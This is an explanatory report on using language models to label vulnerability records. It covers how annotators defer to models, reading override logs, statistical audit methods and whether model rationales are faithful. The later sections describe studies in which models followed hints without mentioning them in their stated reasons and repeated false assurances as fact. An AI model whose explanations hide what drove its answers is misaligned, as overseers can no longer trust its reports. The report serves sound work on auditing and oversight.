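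*Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (Itoku, Theil and colleagues, 2025) reports a study from Amazon in which four annotators judged whether one concept is essential to another, for example whether mentoring requires verbal communication. All four agreed on only 22% of the 973 pairs, and they settled the rest in discussions that took about four minutes per pair.

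The researchers then compared the settled labels with a model's answers on 324 pairs and found 16 disagreements. The original annotators spent about a minute reviewing each one and sided with the model every time. If they had been equally likely to choose either answer, they would have chosen the model's all 16 times in about one of every 65,000 attempts.

The model may have been right in all 16 cases. But the annotators read its reasoning during the review, and nobody wrote an equally fluent argument for the original label, so the model's argument may have persuaded them whether or not it was correct. The review also left out the 308 pairs on which the model's labels matched the human ones, so it could not reveal errors common to both.

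### Three ways to limit deference

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) mainly studies how language models rely on other software, but it also summarizes earlier research on people. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. An analyst who accepts the model's wrong Scope value makes an error of commission. An analyst who checks only a flagged Scope value and misses a wrong Privileges Required value that was not flagged makes an error of omission.

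According to the same summary, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. It may therefore help to have the model quote the sentence that supports each value, as Ma and colleagues' system does for some fields. An analyst can check a quotation in seconds, but may still miss a contradictory sentence elsewhere in the report.

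Having people decide before they see the model's answer reduces over-reliance, according to the research summarized in *Trusting the Tool*. Gao and colleagues used this method for that reason, as Kaur did when coding 20 bug reports blind, but they did not measure how much it helped. The analyst has to do the whole task, so the model saves little or no time on those records. An organization could limit the extra work by using this method only for fields that can change a deadline, such as Technical Impact.

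In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) had one expert and an open model, OLMo2-32B, each classify 1,615 claims from an extremist forum by whether they deserved fact-checking. A second expert judged the 754 claims on which the first expert and the model disagreed or the model gave inconsistent answers when asked repeatedly. This judge saw both labels in random order, without being told which came from the model, and could reject both.

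The judge chose the person's label in 78% of these cases, the model's in 18%, and another label in the rest. This is very different from the unanimous result at Amazon, but the tasks and models also differed, so hiding the source of each label may not be the reason. Ocampo and colleagues did not include a judge who knew which label came from the person and which from the model.

The study compared the final labels from the model-assisted process with those from an all-human process, in which three experts labelled every claim and a fourth settled three-way splits. Agreement was high (Cohen's kappa was 0.80), but partly because both processes used the first expert's labels. About 90% of the final labels from the model-assisted process matched that expert's. The model-assisted process needed 2,369 human decisions instead of 4,918.

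In a vulnerability record, the analyst would need to see only the values, such as "Low" and "High", because a written reason could reveal which answer came from the model.

**Showing two conflicting answers.** In *Double Triangle Annotation*, two models transcribed entries from a nineteenth-century French medical directory, and a person saw both versions wherever they differed. A second pair of models and another reviewer did the same, and a final reviewer settled the remaining differences. On one page with 380 fields, the models got between 4.4% and 14.1% of words wrong. After one reviewer, the error rate fell to 3.0% for one pair of models and 0.8% for the other. After the final review, it was 0.3%.

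The design is meant to keep reviewers from anchoring on a single suggestion, but the experiment measured only transcription errors. Both remaining errors show that people can still anchor on a pair of suggestions. In one, the models suggested "Taitbout" and "Taihout" for a name printed as "Taibout", and the reviewer chose "Taitbout". In the other, the final reviewer accepted "Douvillé" without its accent.

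This problem cannot arise in the same way for Attack Complexity, User Interaction or Scope, which have only two permitted values. If two models disagree on one of these fields, the analyst sees every possible answer and gets no hint about which to choose. On a field with three or more values, both suggestions may be wrong.

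## What does a record of overrides show about reliability?

An override corrects one record, but an organization that logs its reviews can look for patterns across hundreds of them and estimate how often the model is wrong. The log is easy to misread, mainly because analysts usually see only the outputs that a program has flagged as uncertain.

### What to write down

For the clinic's booking report, a log entry might look like this:

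| Item | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The report, exactly as the model received it | Rerunning the case on another model |
| Model's value | Confidentiality: High | Comparing with the final value |
| Confidence signal | Three of five runs agreed | Checking whether low confidence predicts errors |
| Rationale | "Exposes medical information" | Finding a criterion that needs rewording |
| Final value | Low | Counting overrides by category |
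| Analyst | Reviewer 7 | Comparing reviewers |
| Reason | Only three facts about each patient | Separating model errors from other causes |
| Versions | Prompt 12, taxonomy 3, model release | Comparing results before and after a change |
| Selection | Flagged for low confidence | Weighting the record correctly in estimates |

The log also has to include reviews where the analyst kept the model's value, because calculating an override rate requires them. Kaur's paper doesn't report an override rate.

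Analysts override values for different reasons, some of which have little to do with the model. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts doctors' overrides of AI recommendations into five types. A doctor may have information missing from the system, judge the same facts differently, lack time, have to follow a local rule, or lack the skill to carry out the recommendation. The scheme comes from a company's work in clinics, and the company has not yet published a test of it.

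The first two types matter most for vulnerability records. If an analyst changes a value after reading the vendor's advisory, the model needs the advisory. If the analyst changes it using only the text the model had, the prompt or the criteria may need revision. *The record is part of the task* (2026), a study of maintenance and safety reports, makes a similar distinction. Its auditors counted a disagreement as a model error only if the text supported the recorded label and the model had missed it.

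### Comparing original and final values

Suppose analysts review 200 values for Confidentiality and override 60 of them. In this invented table, the rows show the model's value and the columns show the analyst's.

| Model's value | Final: High | Final: Low | Final: None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 34 | 6 | 110 |
| Low | 5 | 40 | 7 | 52 |
| None | 2 | 6 | 30 | 38 |
| Total | 77 | 80 | 43 | 200 |

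Of the 60 overrides, 39 switched a value between High and Low. Analysts lowered 47 values and raised only 13. If each override were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur about once in 80,000 logs.

The analysts settled on Low in 80 cases and High in 77. The model rated 34 of the Low cases High, but only 5 of the High cases Low. Because the two groups are about the same size, unequal numbers of cases can't explain the drift toward High. A sensible first fix would be a ruling on when a disclosure counts as High.

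A drift in the overrides shows that the model and the analysts apply different standards, but not whose standard is right. In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026), two models judged the same 32,400 answers to short tasks in English, Spanish and Chinese. GPT-4.1 accepted 2,175 answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected, and rejected only 218 that Haiku accepted. The researchers treated neither judge as correct. Someone reading an override log likewise has to check the disputed cases against the written criteria before blaming the model.

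### Errors that nobody looked for

Suppose these 200 values were the least certain of 1,000, and the organization accepted the other 800 without review. The override rate is 30%, but it applies only to the uncertain outputs.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for bounding the model's accuracy from the reviewed records alone. The model was right on 140 of those records. Its accuracy is 94% if it was also right on every unreviewed record, and 14% if it was wrong on all of them. The overrides don't rule out 14%, though nobody would expect accuracy that low.

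An *audit sample*, a random selection of accepted outputs that an analyst checks, provides the missing information. Suppose an analyst checks 100 of the 800 accepted outputs and finds 8 errors.

| Outputs | Number | Model's errors | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 200 | 60 | 0 |
| Accepted | 800 | about 64 (8% of 800) | about 64 |
| All | 1,000 | about 124 | about 64 |

The model's accuracy is therefore about 87.6%, and the final records are about 93.6% accurate. Correcting the eight errors from the audit would raise their accuracy to 94.4%.

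Pooling the two sets of checks overstates the model's error rate. Analysts found 68 errors in the 300 outputs they checked, or 23%, which is nearly twice the actual rate because two thirds of the checks were on the hardest fifth of the model's outputs.

The audit estimate is also uncertain. For 8 errors in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 4.1% to 15.0%, or 33 to 120 errors among the accepted outputs. The model's accuracy could plausibly be from 82.0% to 90.7%, and the final accuracy from 88.0% to 96.7%. Halving the width of these ranges would take about four times as many audited records.

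These figures assume that the analysts are right. If they miss one error in five in both the review and the audit, the 60 overrides imply 75 errors and the 8 errors found in the audit imply 10. The model's accuracy would then be 84.5%. The final records would contain 15 errors missed in review and 80 in accepted outputs, for an accuracy of 90.5%.

In *Disentangling Language Roles*, people overrode at least one automatic score on 186 of 1,022 flagged answers (18.2%) and on 22 of 300 unflagged ones (7.3%). The researchers take the lower rate as a sign that routine scoring is mostly consistent, but nearly all of the study's 48,600 answers were unflagged. If the 300 were typical, people would have changed at least one score on about 3,500 unflagged answers, almost 19 times the number of flagged answers they changed.

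### How to draw and read an audit sample

Many organizations check a model by reading the records it puts in an important category. For example, an agency might review every flaw the model rates "total" for Technical Impact. This would catch flaws the model wrongly rated "total" but miss those it wrongly rated "partial".

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, measured how much such a check can miss. A small language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. It seldom called an on-site job remote, so it would have looked highly accurate in a check of the postings it had labelled remote, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. The missed jobs paid more than the ones it caught, because the model tended to overlook remote work mentioned only once in a long posting, and long postings tended to be for better-paid jobs. The labels therefore understated the pay gap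 between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%, and labelling more postings would not have corrected this.

Farahat recommends sampling from both groups and concentrating on places where missed cases are likely. The sampling needs careful planning because a single audited posting in the largest group could represent 300 others, so one misreading would shift the estimate a lot. In the example with 800 accepted outputs, each audited record represents eight.

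Auditors should also work without seeing the model's answer. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, had a person review the model's annotations with those annotations visible, and describes the result as a measure of agreement rather than accuracy. Other information may also sway auditors. Farahat found inconclusive evidence that seeing the salary changed how a reader judged whether a job was remote. For vulnerability records, it would be prudent to hide the published severity score.

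Confidence levels can help organize an audit even if they are badly calibrated. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions by confidence and simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers for each sampling method. When they sampled each group in proportion to its size, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points. When they took the same number of answers from every group, the typical error was 4.6 points, because too many of the checked answers came from small groups.

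A second model could do the auditing more cheaply, but people would first have to measure how often it accepts right and wrong answers. If it accepts 95% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones and 88% of all answers, the first model's estimated accuracy is (0.88 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 87%. When the checker accepts right and wrong answers at similar rates, the divisor is small, so any error in the measured rates has a larger effect on the estimate. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of models on the exam questions and found that this method would have needed fewer human labels than a direct audit in only six.

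### Forty uncertain items and 24 random ones

Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) used both kinds of check in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*. They needed reference labels for 23 clinical-trial protocols, which set out how a trial will run. Each protocol had up to 40 items to extract, such as the sponsor or the definition of a serious side effect, making about 920 in total.

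For each item, GPT-5 received the protocol and three candidate answers, one from a person and two from older models. It chose an answer or wrote a new one, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Two experts divided the 40 items with the lowest confidence between them and confirmed GPT-5's answer on 35. Both experts also checked 24 random items from the rest and confirmed all of them. The researchers concluded that the labels were about as accurate as if two people had independently annotated every item by hand.

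The random sample is the right kind of evidence, but it is too small to support that conclusion. If a share *e* of the remaining items is wrong, the chance of drawing 24 correct ones is (1 − *e*)²⁴:

| True error rate | Chance of finding no errors in 24 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 79% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 11.7% | 5% |

By the usual 95% standard, the result is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. Among the roughly 880 items outside the low-confidence group, that would be about 100 errors. To show that the rate is below 5%, the experts would have had to check 59 random items without finding an error, and to show that it is below 1%, they would have needed 299. (These figures are for a large collection, and a set of 880 needs somewhat fewer.)

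The checks also don't establish that GPT-5's confidence was useful for finding errors. All five errors were in the low-confidence group, but that would happen about 9% of the time if the errors were distributed at random among the 64 reviewed items.

The researchers also did not have two people annotate the protocols by hand, so they had no measured accuracy to compare with. The experts were confirming answers GPT-5 had already given, and people tend to defer to a model. The quality of these labels matters because the researchers used them to score their extraction system, which got 87.8%.

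### Correcting the totals

Organizations often care more about totals than about individual records. A security team might want to know how many of the 1,000 flaws seriously threaten confidentiality. The model rated 110 of the reviewed flaws and 440 of the accepted ones High, or 550 in total. Review lowers the count among the reviewed flaws to 77 and the total to 517, but the count of 440 among flaws accepted without review may still be too high.

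Suppose that the 100 audited records included 58 that the model had rated High. The auditor lowered six of these and raised one other record to High, which left 53. (The eighth error was a mix-up between Low and None.)

The stratified estimate multiplies the share of High values in each group by the size of the group, and adds the results:

- Reviewed: 200 × 77/200 = 77
- Accepted: 800 × 53/100 = 424
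- Total: 77 + 424 = 501

Its variance is the sum, over the groups, of *N*² × (1 − *n*/*N*) × *S*² / *n*. Here *N* is the size of the group, *n* is the number of records checked, and *S*² is the variance of the yes-or-no answers, which equals *p*(1 − *p*) × *n*/(*n* − 1) for a share *p*. The reviewed group contributes nothing, because analysts checked all of it and 1 − *n*/*N* is zero. For the accepted group, *S*² is 0.2516:

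- Margin of error = 1.96 × 800 × √(0.875 × 0.2516 / 100) = 74

The estimate is therefore 501 ± 74, which is too vague to show that 550 is wrong.

This calculation ignores the model's values for the 700 accepted records that nobody checked. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, makes use of them. It starts from the model's total and subtracts the model's average error in the audit sample. In the sample, the model rated 58 records High when the right number was 53, so it overcounted by 5 per 100:

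- Accepted: 440 − 800 × 0.05 = 400
- Total: 77 + 400 = 477

The two estimates differ because, by chance, High ratings made up 58% of the audit sample and 55% of all accepted outputs. Prediction-powered inference corrects for this difference.

It is also more precise, because its uncertainty depends on how much the model's errors vary, and most outputs have no error. The differences between the model's value and the auditor's are +1 for six records, −1 for one record and 0 for the other 93, which gives a variance of 0.0682:

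- Margin of error = 1.96 × 800 × √(0.875 × 0.0682 / 100) = 38

The result, 477 ± 38, rules out 550 and narrowly rules out 517. The margin is approximate because it is based on only seven relevant errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the "difference estimator".

If the model's errors vary too much, using its values makes the estimate less precise than using the audit alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the model's values by a weight calculated from the data. In the example, a weight of 0 gives 501 and a weight of 1 gives 477. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the model is biased.

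Design-based supervised learning, by Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, gives every record a corrected value that analysts can then add up or use in a regression:

- Corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / π

Here π is the chance that a person would check the record. For an unchecked record, the corrected value is just the prediction. In the simplest version, the prediction is the model's own answer, with 1 for High and 0 for anything else. (Egami and colleagues train a separate program to predict the human label from the model's answer and other information.)

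Each accepted record had a 100 in 800 chance of an audit, so π is 0.125. If the model said High and the auditor said Low, the corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.125, or −7. This value makes no sense for a single record, but the sum of the corrected values is right. The six records the auditor lowered each subtract 8 from the model's count of 440, and the one the auditor raised adds 8, which gives 400 again.

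For the 200 uncertain records, the chance of human review, π, is 1, so the corrected value is the analyst's label. If nobody audits accepted outputs, their π is zero, and the correction can't be computed because it divides by π. Egami and colleagues therefore require every record to have a known, nonzero chance of human review. An organization can still send every uncertain output to an analyst, provided each accepted output also has some known chance of review.

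Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 datasets with 100 human labels each. On a misinformation task, a model was 77.6% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals based on its raw labels contained the true share of misinformation only 0.6% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it 96.2% of the time. The typical error was 9.2 percentage points with the raw labels, 5.0 with the 100 human labels alone, and 4.3 with the correction. On a toxicity task, where the model was 56.6% accurate, adding its labels to the human ones reduced the typical error by 0.1 points.

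*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four datasets, with labels from four models. Both were more accurate on average than human labels alone. Design-based supervised learning did better overall but was less consistent, and on one dataset it did worse than the human labels. The methods became unstable with fewer than 200 human labels. Egami and colleagues managed with 100, probably because they estimated simple shares, while this comparison estimated five numbers in a regression.

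How the audit sample is drawn also matters. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of online conversations, ran simulated audits on data that people had already fully labelled. The 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time in 47 of the tested combinations with uniform sampling, 23 with design-based supervised learning and 12 with a stratified sample.

These methods have conditions that are easy to break when using an override log. One, according to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), is that the predictions must not depend on the data used to correct them. A team that puts audited records into the prompt as examples therefore needs newly audited records to measure the improved model.

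The other condition is that the audit labels are correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) relaxes this condition by having two people label each audited record and an expert adjudicate some of the records. In tests, using all of these labels reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's. If the expert sees only the records on which the two people disagree, errors they share go uncorrected, so the expert must also see a random sample of the records on which they agree.

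### When the override rate falls

Suppose that the override rate on reviewed outputs falls from 30% in spring to 21% in autumn. This may mean that the model has improved. If analysts caught six out of seven errors in both seasons, the model's error rate on these outputs would have fallen from 35% to 24.5%.

The override rate may also have fallen because the cases became easier. Suppose analysts override 45% of values from vague reports and 15% from clear ones. If they review 100 of each, they override 60 of 200, or 30%. If they review 40 vague reports and 160 clear ones, they override 42, or 21%, even though neither the model nor the analysts have changed.

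Or the analysts may have become less careful. If the model is still wrong on 35% of the outputs but analysts now catch only 60% of the errors, the override rate is again 21%.

Singh and colleagues give the example of a clinician who accepts 95% of an AI's recommendations without evaluating them, and whose acceptances look like agreement but provide almost no information. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cautions that a recorded approval does not show that the approved work is correct. A high override rate is also ambiguous. In studies, clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, which many researchers attribute to fatigue and irrelevant alerts.

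Three checks can separate the explanations:

| Check | Better model | Easier cases | Less careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the old and new models on the same records, with labels that people assigned blind | New model makes fewer errors | No change | No change |
| Compare override rates among similar cases | Rate falls | Rate stays the same | Rate falls |
| Add known errors to the review queue | Analysts catch the same share | Analysts catch the same share | Analysts catch a smaller share |

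More than one explanation may be true, so all three checks are worth doing. The version numbers in the log can sometimes save effort, because the model is unlikely to have improved if it, the prompt and the taxonomy have not changed.

The override rate can also change when the program selects outputs for review differently. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) compared ways of choosing which of 136 patients' treatment histories clinicians should check. Reducing the remaining error to 5% took 63 reviews with the best method and about 112 with random selection. Clinicians would have made about the same number of corrections either way, so their override rate would have been almost 1.8 times as high with the best method. The rate can therefore rise or fall with the program's ability to find errors.

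The most direct way to test the reviewers is to plant errors in the records they check. The planted errors should resemble the model's real mistakes, and someone must remove them before the records are released. If analysts catch 40 of 50, the 95% Wilson interval for their catch rate is 67% to 89%, which excludes the 60% rate in the example of careless review.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends measuring the quality of oversight, and argues that people find it harder to intervene reliably as systems become more capable. An accurate model makes few errors, so analysts get little practice at catching them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including cases known to be wrong in reviewers' training, and ensuring that overrides don't count against reviewers when managers measure how many cases they process. Otherwise, an analyst who is paid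 to clear a queue has a reason to agree with the model.

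## Do the model's written reasons show how it decided?

The log entry for the clinic's booking report has a space for the model's *rationale*, the reason it wrote for the value it chose. Suppose that the model rated Confidentiality High and gave this (invented) rationale:

> The attacker saw another patient's reason for visiting the clinic. This is medical information, and its disclosure has a direct, serious impact.

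A reviewer could ask three things about it:

| Property | Question | How to check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Are the facts in the report? | Read the report | "The attacker downloaded every patient's file" |
| Support | Do the facts justify the value? | Read the criteria | "The attack works over the internet, so the impact is High" |
| Faithfulness | Does the rationale describe what led the model to the value? | Change the report and run the model again | The model chose High because the prompt contained an older record rated High |

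The rationale is grounded, and it supports High unless the criteria require more than three facts about each patient. But an analyst can't tell from reading it whether it is faithful to how the model decided. A model that had copied High from an older record could have written the same two sentences. To test this, an analyst could replace "reason for the visit" with "room number" in the report. If the model still answered High, the medical information probably wasn't decisive.

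*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines *faithfulness* strictly. To be faithful, an explanation must identify every causal factor and correctly describe how those factors combined. The paper acknowledges that an incomplete explanation can still be informative.

### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

A model can choose the right value and still give a rationale that is ungrounded or doesn't support it. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, measured how often this happens when models look for flaws in code. They gave ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, the flawed and repaired versions of code from 114 CVEs. Each model had to decide whether each version was vulnerable and state the root cause, once with a basic prompt and once with a prompt that named the CWE category, which made 4,560 answers in all.

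GPT-5 compared each stated cause with a human-verified diagnosis. The researchers checked 400 of these comparisons by hand and found that GPT-5 was wrong about 9% of the causes it rejected and 1.5% of those it accepted.

| Prompt | Correct verdicts | With a wrong cause |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,172 | 406 (34.6%) |
| CWE category given | 1,222 | 319 (26.1%) |
| Both | 2,394 | 725 (30.3%) |

If GPT-5's mistakes were equally common among the correct verdicts, the overall share would be about 29%.

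In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified a function as vulnerable. The flaw was an out-of-bounds read in a call to `strncpy`, which copies text. The model's explanation instead faulted a later call to `sprintf` for writing without a bounds check, and described the use of `strncpy` as "good practice". In a vulnerability record, the same reasoning could easily produce CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write) instead of CWE-125 (out-of-bounds read), and a developer who followed it would repair the wrong line.

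Luck explains part of the result. Only 52.5% of the 4,560 verdicts were correct, barely better than a coin toss, and a model that guesses the right verdict seldom gives the right cause. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the flawed samples but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%. Correct guesses should be more common for Scope, which has two values, than for the weakness category, which has hundreds.

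From the 400 hand-checked answers, Lu and colleagues also built a codebook of 12 failure modes. One is looking at the wrong part of the code, four involve misreading the code, four involve faulty logic, and three involve invented, far-fetched or repetitive content. Models often ignored evidence against their conclusion or misread the logic within a single function, and less often invented variables and function calls. An analyst can catch an invented function with a text search, but has to read the rest of the code to notice that the model ignored evidence.

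In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026), six models filled in a form instead of explaining their reasoning in prose. They recorded each variable that pointed to memory, each operation on it, the resulting state and a verdict. The researchers' auditing system then checked these records for eight classes of error, such as a missing operation or a verdict that contradicts the model's own findings. Most of the checks compare the record with the code, or one part of the record with another, without using a language model.

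The researchers tested whether eight classes were enough by asking three other models to list the errors in 3,000 records in their own words. The models produced 324 different labels, and all but 11 fitted the eight classes. Those 11 accounted for only 21 of the 41,365 reported errors. The classes seem broad enough, but the counts are less dependable, because DeepSeek-V3 reported about twice as many errors as either of the other two models on the same records.

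The auditing system found errors about as often behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones:

| Error in the record | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or invented variables and operations | 51% | 48% |
| Steps that cite an undeclared path through the code | 23% | 22% |
| Missing steps | 31% | 31% |
| Wrong change of state | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict contradicts the findings | 64% | 59% |

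An error in the record therefore showed that the explanation needed correcting, but it was almost useless for judging how confident to be in the verdict.

Lu and colleagues' totals are very different from Hu's, implying that about 98% of incorrect verdicts came with a wrong cause. The studies measured different things. A model that calls flawed code safe cannot also name the flaw, so in Lu's study a wrong verdict almost guaranteed a wrong cause. Hu's checks test for mistakes in the record whatever the verdict is.

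Two of Hu and colleagues' headline figures should be read with caution. Their abstract says that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but their results do not include this figure. The closest number, 61%, is the share of Claude Sonnet 5's appeals to outside knowledge, such as remembered CVEs, that were wrong. They also report that a language model judging ordinary prose missed 87% of the errors that their system found, but their comparison of individual answers implies that it missed at most 78%. Some of those errors may also have occurred only in the structured records, which the judge did not read.

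Both studies concern code, so the rates may be lower for records based on written reports. Neither study measured faithfulness, or whether the stated reasons match how the model decided. Claude was wrong to blame `sprintf`, but that mistake may have led it to answer "vulnerable".

### Reasons that rest on a false note

A rationale can match the text in the prompt and still be wrong if that text is false. The main experiment in *Trusting the Tool* tested this with 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions, eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits. The prompts included notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The researchers falsified some of the notes to claim either that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm).

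The models relied much more on the assurances than on the alarms. With true notes, deepseek-chat caught 75% of the flawed functions, but this fell to 64% when the notes gave false assurances about the same operations. In a later replication, four of the seven models lost 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the check and found it.

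The written answers show the same difference. Deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in 28%. In other answers, it repeated the false assurance as fact. When the researchers asked it only to check the claims, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually recognize a false assurance but often didn't check for one.

Not every model behaved this way. Qwen-plus disputed assurances more often than alarms. False assurances did not lower its score on the first set of functions, but they lowered it by 11 points on another. Neither kind of false note had much effect on kimi-k2.6, which labeled most functions vulnerable anyway.

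Adding instructions to the prompt did not reliably help. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions, but the gain on new functions was small enough to be chance. A separate call worked better. It checked every claim against the code and listed the refuted ones for the auditing model. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. Qwen-plus gained six points, which could also be chance.

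Vulnerability reports sometimes include unproven assurances, for example a vendor's statement that an attacker needs an administrator's password. A rationale that quotes the statement accurately will pass a check against the report, even if the statement is wrong. For a field that sets a deadline, an analyst should also check whether the report shows that the claim is true or only states it.

### What models leave out of their reasons

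Researchers often test whether a model's explanations are faithful by asking the same question with and without a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to the suggested answer when given the hint, a faithful explanation would mention the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the share of explanations that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. These rates depend partly on the scoring method, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

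Those figures include the "thinking" text that reasoning models write before they answer. A logged rationale is usually part of the answer itself, which reveals less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a program searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had followed it:

| Where the hint-related words occurred | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
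| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

About two thirds of the visible answers therefore left out the hint. Models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned it in 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B left it out of the answer after mentioning it in its thinking in only 19.6% of cases. Keyword matching misses paraphrases and counts unrelated uses of words such as "source" and "pattern".

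Models were especially likely to omit hints that gave a supposed earlier answer of their own. In 72.2% of those cases, they mentioned the hint only in their thinking. Such hints could easily occur in vulnerability work. If a program shows the model a record's old values while asking for new ones, the rationale may not show that the model copied them. Leaving the old values out of the prompt avoids the problem.

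A model can leave an influence out of its rationale without being deceptive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes the argument that a model may do this because it has limited room to write. Either way, the analyst gets a rationale that doesn't mention something that changed the value.

Other experiments test whether written reasoning affects the answer at all. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, inserted an error into one step and made the model continue from there. Gemma 2 9B, a small older model, then gave a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. The kinds of inserted errors differed between these sets, but when the researchers inserted only numerical errors, the rate of wrong answers was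 still sixteen times as high on difficult arithmetic as on school mathematics.

On easy questions, then, the model mostly reached its answer without depending on its written steps. If this carries over to vulnerability records, analysts will learn less about how the model chose a value from its reasoning for an easy field such as Attack Vector than from its reasoning for a harder one such as Scope. The reasoning also cannot have influenced the value if the model wrote the value first.

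### The case for self-explanations

Even so, rationales carry real information about how a model behaves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, make and explain yes-or-no decisions, for example about whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then tried to predict the decision on a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

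- Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones, that had made the same decision. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about how the model works that other models lack.

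Between 5% and 15% of explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

A model can also give reasons that people can test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text to change their own decision about it. Larger models succeeded more often. Prompting models with rationales made the edits look more like human reasoning but less faithful. For the booking report, the model might write that it would choose Low if the page had shown only appointment times. An analyst can make that change and run the model again.

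### What rationales are good for

A rationale can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the model decided. It can direct an analyst to the relevant passage, as the cited sentences do in Ma and colleagues' system. If the model has to quote the passage exactly, a program can also confirm that the words occur in the report.

Rationales can also expose ambiguous definitions. Suppose two runs of the model disagree about Confidentiality for the booking report. In one rationale, the impact is serious because a patient's medical details leaked. In the other, it is limited because each link reveals only one appointment. Both are reasonable readings of "serious impact", so the criterion should specify whether to count harm per person or in total. The criterion is ambiguous whether or not either rationale describes what happened inside the model.

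Grouping errors by the rule the model misapplied depends more on faithfulness. In the invented override log, analysts lowered 34 Confidentiality values from High to Low. Suppose 22 of the rationales treat any personal detail as serious, and another eight count damage that the report only describes as possible. Feng and colleagues found that the second error is one cause of inflated severity. The larger group suggests which criterion to rewrite first. Running the model again with the new wording tests the diagnosis. If most of the 22 values stay High, the stated reason probably didn't produce them.

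Such groups can also show that something other than the rules is at fault. Hu and colleagues' models wrongly reported a failure to release a resource, such as an open file, in 73% of safe functions in that category. The release often happened in code that the models had not seen, and some models made up steps in place of that code. Showing the models more code might help with these errors, but a clearer definition would not help much.

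### When a good argument supports a wrong value

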